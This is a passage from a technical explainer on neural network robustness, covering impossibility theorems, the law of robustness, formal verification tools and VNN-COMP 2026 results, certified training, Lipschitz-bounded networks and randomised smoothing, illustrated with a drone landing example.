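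Theorem 3.4 of the same paper is about computation, again from inexact input. For any randomised program, any $p < 1/2$ and any training set size of at least $3(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$ points, there are training sets for which a network with the lowest possible loss exists, but the program fails with a probability above $p$. The program fails if its answers for the network's outputs on the training points are wrong by at least $1/4 - 3\hat\varepsilon/4$, where $\hat\varepsilon < 1/2$ is the gap between outputs and labels that a near-zero loss still permits. The stripes again show why. A network can fit every label if $\delta$ is positive, but no network of that size can if $\delta$ is zero, and a program that reads the points to finite precision can't distinguish zero from a sufficiently small $\delta$.

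### Putting real sizes into the theorems

Theorem 2.2 applies only when the sample is large enough. If we set $C$ and $q$ to 1, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units needs about 1,000 examples, one with three hidden layers of 100 units needs about a billion, and one with ten layers of 1,000 units needs about $10^{45}$. Unless the unspecified constant is extremely small, the theorem doesn't apply to the deep networks in which researchers usually find adversarial examples.

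The guarantee for the stable network is also of little practical use. For a million examples, with $C$ and $p$ set to 1, the theorem guarantees the network's answers only within a radius of $10^{-24}$ around each example, and it contrasts stable and unstable networks only for shifts smaller than that. One brightness step is about 0.004, and standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a change below about $10^{-16}$ in a number near 1. The radius is so small partly because random sampling sometimes picks extremely thin stripes. If the points instead occupy the first 1,000 stripes, the proof gives a radius of about $6\times10^{-8}$, which is still far below one brightness step.

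Inexact input is also less of a problem for stored images than the theorems suggest. A digital photograph is an exact list of whole numbers, so $\delta$ is either zero or at least one brightness level, and a program can tell which. Bastounis and his co-authors reply that rounding errors during a calculation often have the same effect as small errors in the input. That is a reason to study inexact input, but it doesn't show that rounding can hide a gap of one brightness level, about 0.004.

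*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a similar result, that no algorithm can find exact loss-minimising weights for a certain shallow network. But it notes that this concerns the weights and not the function that the network computes, which is all that someone flying a drone cares about.

The mathematicians' own conclusions range from broad to careful. In their abstract, Bastounis and colleagues present the theorem as the reason nobody has solved the problem of adversarial examples, which claims too much for a result about constructed distributions. In the body of the paper, they write that the problem may still be solvable, but that researchers will have to change their methods and let a network's dimensions vary with the data. In the University of Cambridge announcement of the reconstruction theorem, the researchers said that not all AI is inherently flawed, but that it is reliable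 only in specific areas and with specific methods. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), by imaging researchers, similarly concludes that whether anyone can compute a good reconstruction network depends on the conditions. Colbrook draws the most useful lesson, which is that theorems about which networks exist may have little to do with the networks that training produces.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

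Theorem 2.2 counts against any fixed size of network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offered a more practical rule for choosing the size. They considered a model with $p$ parameters (here $p$ is no longer a probability) and $n$ training examples of $d$ values each, with noisy labels between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the noise. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, so that it has partly fitted the noise, then with high probability, up to constants and logarithms,

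$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, whereas merely fitting the data takes about $n$.

The proof starts with a single function that has Lipschitz constant $L$. In high dimensions, such a function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that it fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a collection of $M$ such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most

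$$M e^{-nd/L^2} = e^{\log M - nd/L^2}$$

A model with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection with $\log M \approx p$, so a fit is very unlikely unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

A dataset the size of the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is 153.6 million. If we scale the inputs to a length of about 1, ignore constants and take $\varepsilon/\sigma = 1$, a network with 50,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The bound falls to about 4 with 10 million parameters and to 1 with 153.6 million.

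These figures are rules of thumb. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimise. For Gaussian inputs and the largest possible margin, $\varepsilon = 1$, the proved bound for the network with 50,000 parameters is at most 0.055 instead of 55. Any function that takes the values −1 and 1 on such inputs has a Lipschitz constant of about 1 or more, so at this size the proved bound does not rule out any such function.

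The law also depends on several conditions. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning every function with a modest Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The parameters can't be enormous, because some three-layer networks with unbounded weights violate the law. The labels must be noisy, and the model must fit part of the noise. Developers can therefore avoid the law by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which this helped.

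The right value of $d$ is also unclear, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predicted that robust networks need between 1 and 10 million parameters. Earlier experiments had found a sharp rise in robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters and smaller gains up to 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters and suggested that robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would give roughly 560 million parameters, within the range of the robustly trained networks of the time. They call the comparison highly speculative.

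### Whether a larger network helps

Both results imply that a network should grow with its data, but by very different amounts. For 50,000 examples, with the constants set to 1, Theorem 2.2 stops applying once the product of $N_i+1$ exceeds about 1,360. Three hidden layers of 11 units exceed that limit, while the law of robustness requires 154 million parameters. However, the data in Theorem 2.2 have noiseless labels and lie almost on a line, whereas the law concerns noisy labels and inputs spread over many dimensions.

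Neither result guarantees that a large network will be stable. Bubeck and Sellke show that $n(d+1)$ parameters can suffice by constructing a function that stores every training example and places a smooth bump around each one. This function fits the data perfectly and has a modest Lipschitz constant, but it returns zero for any input far from the training examples, so it does not generalize to new data. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of network stayed unstable at every size, while another achieved the stability the law allows once it had about $nd$ parameters.

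*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extends the law to any distribution on a bounded region, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that applies however large the model is. For 50,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is almost exactly 1 if $d = 3{,}072$ and about 3 if $d = 10$. So when the data is low-dimensional and there are enough examples, making the model larger cannot keep the Lipschitz constant small.

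*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Each unit puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel. A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits how sharp each crease can be, however large the weights are. The result implies that a smooth fit needs roughly one unit per training example, up to the logarithmic factor.

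Peter also extends the result to data in which each example depends on the one before, such as successive frames from a drone's camera. If the examples form a stationary Markov chain (the next depends only on the current one, and the overall distribution stays the same), the bound is unchanged, but applying it takes more data.

Classifiers need a different measure of stability, because multiplying a classifier's internal scores by ten makes their Lipschitz constant ten times larger without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They assume isoperimetry and a finite set of possible classifiers, none of which is perfect on the true distribution. The logarithm of the number of classifiers, $p$, serves as the parameter count. If a classifier's training error is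 below the best possible true error rate, its average distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ when $d$ is large, so a stable fit again needs $p$ to be about $nd$. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and better test accuracy. However, the average distance can be large even when some inputs lie very close to the boundary.

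## Proving what a trained network can output

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a specification $\psi$ of the acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that $f(x)$ meets $\psi$ for every $x$ in $X$. Such a proof is a worst-case guarantee, which cannot be inferred from the network's average distance from a wrong answer.

For the drone, $X$ might contain every image that differs from one photograph of the landing pad by at most one brightness level per pixel, and $\psi$ might require a position estimate within 10 centimetres of the truth. A verifier checks whether some $x$ in $X$ violates $\psi$. It returns such a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every case given enough time.

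### From loose bounds to a proof

The cheapest method pushes ranges of values through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, then $Wx+b$ lies between

$$W^+l + W^-u + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^+u + W^-l + b$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. The ReLU step then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. These intervals are always valid, but they lose track of how the values depend on each other.

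Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

which is always 0. With intervals, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies somewhere between −1 and 1. The method can't even prove that $y$ stays below 0.9.

Linear bounds do better because they keep $x$ in the formula. When a unit's input can be negative or positive, with $l < 0 < u$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

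$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. If we choose $\lambda = 1/2$ and subtract one unit's bounds from the other's, $x$ cancels and leaves $-1/2 \le y \le 1/2$. The bounds are still loose because no straight line can match the ReLU's bend at zero.

Splitting the range at zero removes the bend from each half. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, both units output $x$, so $y = x - x = 0$. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, both units output 0, so $y = 0$. The two halves cover every input, which completes the proof. The same split barely tightens the interval bounds, which are still −1 to 1 on the positive half. Using intervals to prove that $y$ stays within 0.01 of zero would require splitting that half into 100 pieces.

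*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, applies these steps to a full network. The verifier works backward from the output to the input to get linear bounds on the output, then adjusts the slope $\lambda$ of every unit to tighten them. If the bounds still don't prove the property, it picks a unit that could be on or off and computes new bounds for each case. It repeats this for every case still unproven, handling thousands at a time on a graphics processor (GPU). This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks because, once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a single linear formula and linear programming can determine whether the property holds.

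Other tools describe a set of values as a zonotope, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre $c$ plus a sum of fixed directions $g_j$, each scaled by its own factor:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_j \beta_j g_j \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

Two values that depend on the same input share a factor $\beta_j$, so a zonotope preserves part of their relationship. In the example, zonotopes also give the range −1/2 to 1/2 before any split.

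Keeping these relationships matters more as networks get deeper. In one test on handwritten-digit networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals in some of the hidden layers to save memory. The final bounds moved by 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 to 800 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still valid, but those for the six-layer network were too wide to be useful.

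### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "a or not b or c". A network can encode the list, so a fast, complete verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

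One way to build such a network gives each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For the clause above, one hidden unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1-b) - c\big)$$

For inputs of 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units per variable rule out fractional inputs, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ is zero only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The second output, $y_2$, is the sum of these differences. Some input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ exactly when the clauses have a solution. The network has only one hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks.

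If no fast method for NP-complete problems exists, as most computer scientists believe, then every complete verifier will be slow on some networks. The theorem does not imply that those networks resemble trained ones, or that they are small enough to matter in practice. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools settled all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

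Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and selects one of five turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives far too many on-off patterns to check one by one. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, and three tools settled all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on each of the first dozen checks.

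This is partly because many units stay on, or stay off, over the whole set of inputs, so the verifier never has to split them. Even when a unit can switch, its state may not affect the result. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) credits Reluplex's success to splitting a unit only when necessary, and *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that Reluplex can often safely ignore many of the ReLU constraints.

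But typical cases aren't always easy. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5 percent remained unresolved, ranging from 1 percent for some networks to 14 percent for another. This was despite the classifiers' developers having used training methods that make verification easier. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

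### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the other six benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed the extended track. The following counts cover only the regular track.

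| Tool | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the instances and has now won every year since 2021. Thirteen tools took part, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked a year earlier.

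Bak and Wehbe, of Stony Brook University, had an AI write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. They used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Their university also entered nnenum, an older tool that supports fewer benchmarks, does not use a GPU and settled fewer than half as many instances. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes and other known techniques with a fast GPU search that its developers call "maybe new". Its result is good evidence for the sceptics' view that existing mathematics can go much further with more engineering. It doesn't show that a novice could have done the same, because Bak has years of experience with verifiers and helps to organise the competition.

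The share of instances settled says little about how often verification would work on a network that someone wants to deploy. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Some proposers removed questions that were too easy, and the participants themselves voted on what to include. Results for separate benchmarks are more informative. These are α,β-CROWN's:

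| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

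How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG16, an image classifier, is roughly 2,000 times as large as the ViT networks, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance and left more than a third of the ViT instances open. The VGG16 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values, and their time limits average 20 minutes. The ViT networks are vision transformers, which are related in design to language models. They multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing units as on or off does not make the network linear. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these networks to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

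The sets of inputs are often tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The drone moves by far more than that between two frames. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 instances.

A benchmark on aircraft taxiing covers larger and more meaningful changes by placing an image generator in front of the network. The inputs are then the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the scenery, instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. However, the proofs apply only to the images the generator produces, and a real camera may produce different ones.

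### Wrong answers

The competition's count of wrong answers includes failures to supply a valid counterexample, so not every wrong answer is a false proof. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on the safeNLP benchmark. It settled 89 percent of that benchmark correctly, but the penalties for wrong answers reduced its score there to zero.

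The count also misses some errors. When a tool declares a property proved, the organisers mark it wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT declared all 200 properties proved, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT got no penalties there, though it got 10 on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark's designers had used a strong search to remove images with counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound tools. A program that always answered "proved" might therefore have scored just as well on this benchmark. ACT's result could be correct, but the competition doesn't confirm it.

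Some answers recorded as proofs are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report the property as proved, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, sometimes give only a probabilistic guarantee.

To catch more errors, α,β-CROWN's developers contributed SoundnessBench, which includes networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches struggle to find. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received its other eight penalties there.

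### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. Single precision, a common number format for networks, cannot store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A network that does this addition and then subtracts 16,777,216 outputs 0, but it outputs 1 if it subtracts first and adds 1 last. In real arithmetic, both orders give 1.

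Rounding affects proofs in two ways. A verifier may round a bound in the wrong direction and report a false property as proved. A proof may also be correct for real numbers while the deployed program, which rounds, violates the specification. Reluplex used the usual rounded arithmetic, called floating-point, for speed.

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when their tool runs on an ordinary processor, though it can also use a GPU to handle larger networks. To account for rounding in the deployed program, an engineer can calculate the largest possible error and have the verifier prove the property with a larger margin.

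Rounding also used to let contradictory answers count as correct in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the allowed set. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed program. If that output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program rounds too, so borderline cases can still depend on how it does the arithmetic.

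### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property has been proved comes with no such evidence by default, so users have to trust the verifier, and a fast verifier is a large, complicated program that may contain bugs. This worry is obvious with Vibecheck but applies equally to tools that people wrote.

A proof certificate solves this by recording enough of the verifier's reasoning for a small, separate program to check. For the network with two identical units, suppose the property is that $y < 0.1$. The certificate first lists the cases, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$, and the checker confirms that together they cover every input. For each case, the certificate then gives a list of multipliers. In the first case, the relevant facts are

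$$r_1 = x, \qquad r_2 = x, \qquad y = r_1 - r_2, \qquad y \ge 0.1$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the outputs of the two units and the last inequality assumes that the property is false. Adding the facts with the right multipliers cancels every variable and leaves $0 \ge 0.1$, which is impossible. The checker can do these sums with exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. If the verifier has made a mistake, the sums don't work out and the checker rejects the certificate.

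ARIA plans the same division of labour for AI-written proofs. A certificate does not protect against rounding in the deployed network, because it describes a network that calculates with real numbers. Certificates can also be enormous, since a difficult proof may contain a vast number of cases. If NP differs from co-NP, as computer scientists generally believe, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof of any kind.

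The competition does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on producing them and call a requirement a longer-term goal.

### How large a network, and for which property

VGG16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, has 138 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs for a language model of similar size, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), turns each one into a list of numbers and predicts the next token. The proofs show that a small change to those numbers does not alter the most likely next token. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, too many to bound one by one, so the method checks the 20 strongest candidates directly and uses a Lipschitz bound to rule out the rest. The tests covered 50 samples for each size of change.

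Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for an even larger network, with about 1.1 billion weights in a single hidden layer, but they were testing memory use, not proving a useful property. The calculation used about 27 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, or half that on each of two. They found that branch and bound uses most of its memory for the adjustable slopes of individual units, so spreading the weights over more GPUs would not solve the memory problem.

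Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team, whose title presents it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. That goal is still a long way off, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG16, and Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion. Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish parameter counts. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness in order to scale, so they may fail to prove properties that are true.

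A faster verifier would still need a suitable set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers properties that must hold for every text up to a given length. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and check its answers would have to test every such text, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Verifiers that look inside the network can avoid testing every text only if the set has a compact description, such as a box of numbers or a simple grammar, and the set of all ways to ask for dangerous advice has no such description.

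The safeNLP benchmark uses a workaround. One of its two networks is a small classifier that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Each question was reworded many times, and an existing language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all versions of a question. A successful proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found on this benchmark are points inside such boxes, and some may not correspond to any sentence.

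## Building networks whose robustness can be proved

A verifier cannot change the network it checks, and its bounds on an ordinary network are often too loose to prove anything. Developers can instead train or design a network to be easy to verify. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that making a network easy to verify is a separate goal from making it robust. A network may resist every known attack even though nobody can prove that it will resist the next one. A linear classifier is easy to analyse, but a tiny change to its input may still reverse its answer.

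The usual measure is certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no change up to a given size alters the answer. Researchers measure the size of a change $\delta$ in two ways, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

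The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The images within a given distance of the original form a "ball" around it.

Certified accuracy can be measured only on labelled test images. In flight, a program could calculate a safe radius for each new camera frame, but the radius would show only that the network's answer is stable. If the network is wrong about the frame, it gives the same wrong answer for every image within that radius.

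### Training against a proved bound

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each training image. Calculating that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training, which trains on altered images, runs an attack to find a bad point $x_{\text{adv}}$, so it underestimates the worst loss whenever the attack misses a worse point. Certified training uses a proved upper bound instead:

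$$\ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \ell_{\text{ver}}(x,y)$$

To get $\ell_{\text{ver}}$, the training program passes intervals through the network, as a verifier does, and finds the smallest lead the correct class could have over each other class. It then calculates the loss as if all these smallest leads occurred at once. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

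The two-unit network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always outputs 0, but multiplying both terms by a weight $a$ gives interval bounds of $-a$ and $a$. Training can tighten these bounds by shrinking $a$, which doesn't change the output. In a real classifier, many of the weights that widen the intervals also help distinguish the classes, so shrinking them lowers ordinary accuracy.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that interval bounds currently give the best results in training, even though they are among the loosest. But the newest methods no longer minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR computes bounds only for a small box around the point found by an attack, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack's loss and the proved bound. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that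 the network is robust, and developers have to run a verifier on the finished network.

These methods have many settings, and earlier researchers usually reported a single combination that compared well with rival methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos had an optimiser try 300 combinations per benchmark and kept those that no other combination beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, this tuning raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method, from 71.5 to 76.8 percent and its certified accuracy from 54.0 to 59.9 percent. Much of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP had come from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones.

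Tuning helped much less with changes of up to 8/255. The four main methods reached certified accuracies of 34.4 to 35.4 percent, while plain interval training had already reached 35.0 percent in 2021. New loss functions have not raised that figure much either, so better engineering of existing methods seems to have stopped producing gains at this size of change.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated because, to match earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the same images on which they reported the results. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Verification also remained slow. Checking the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours of computing, or 208 hours with a shorter time limit that left the comparison unchanged.

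### Limiting how far each layer can stretch its input

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For ten layers with a constant of 3 each, that product is 59,049, which is too large to be useful. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

A ReLU step already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix $W$, which is the most $W$ can stretch any input. Developers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without changing its length. A training penalty for departing from $W^\top W = I$ keeps $W$ only approximately orthogonal. A stricter method calculates $W$ from a freely adjustable square matrix $\theta$ with a formula such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which gives an orthogonal matrix for every $\theta$. Training can also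 start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

Once a network has a known constant $L$, a single run gives a safe radius. If $M$ is the margin between the highest score and the runner-up, then under the $\ell_2$ norm

$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

An input change of length $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $Lr$. In the worst case, the top score falls by $Lr/\sqrt2$ and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by $\sqrt2\,Lr$. With $L = 1$ and a gap of $M = 0.6$, no change shorter than about 0.42 can alter the answer.

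A large margin does not guarantee robustness if $L$ is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it. A network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. Such a network still needs a training loss that rewards large margins; otherwise its certified radii are valid but close to zero.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. They could not use the attention layers of a standard transformer, which have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. Their networks instead mix information across an image by shifting parts of it horizontally and vertically. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii, so this approach is not yet an option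 for today's language models.

Larger networks had higher certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet categories, making the network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. This agrees in direction with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Adding artificial images from a generative model to the training data raised the larger network's score to 54.9 percent. Brau and colleagues also cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent. These results support sceptics who blame a shortage of data, at least for this method.

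The radius can be trusted only if the program that calculates it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and co-workers found serious flaws in the published code of one method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.4 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and $R$ too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic to save time, so its constant of 1 depends on how well rounding errors are controlled.

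### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version. The program makes many copies of the image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. It runs the classifier on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets that class, and $p$ is above 1/2, the answer cannot change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

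$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$, so $R \approx 1.16$.

The proof is again a Lipschitz argument. As a function of the image, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however erratic the original classifier is. The class keeps its majority until $p$ falls to 1/2, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is zero. Reducing $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to zero requires a change to the image of length at least $\sigma$ times its initial value, or $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

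Nobody knows $p$, so the program has to estimate it from the votes. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the same class, then with 99.9 percent confidence $p$ is at least about 0.987, and the radius drops from 1.16 to 1.11. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies shows only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.60. With 100,000 copies the limit is 1.91, and a radius of 3.2 would take nearly 90 billion copies.

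In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took an average of 14 seconds on a powerful graphics card. A prediction without a certified radius needs only about 100 copies, which would take 0.14 seconds at the same speed. That is still about four times too slow for a drone's camera at 30 frames a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification, using a linear approximation of the network around each image. The standard smoothing theorem does not cover the error in that approximation, so the faster method needs its own proof.

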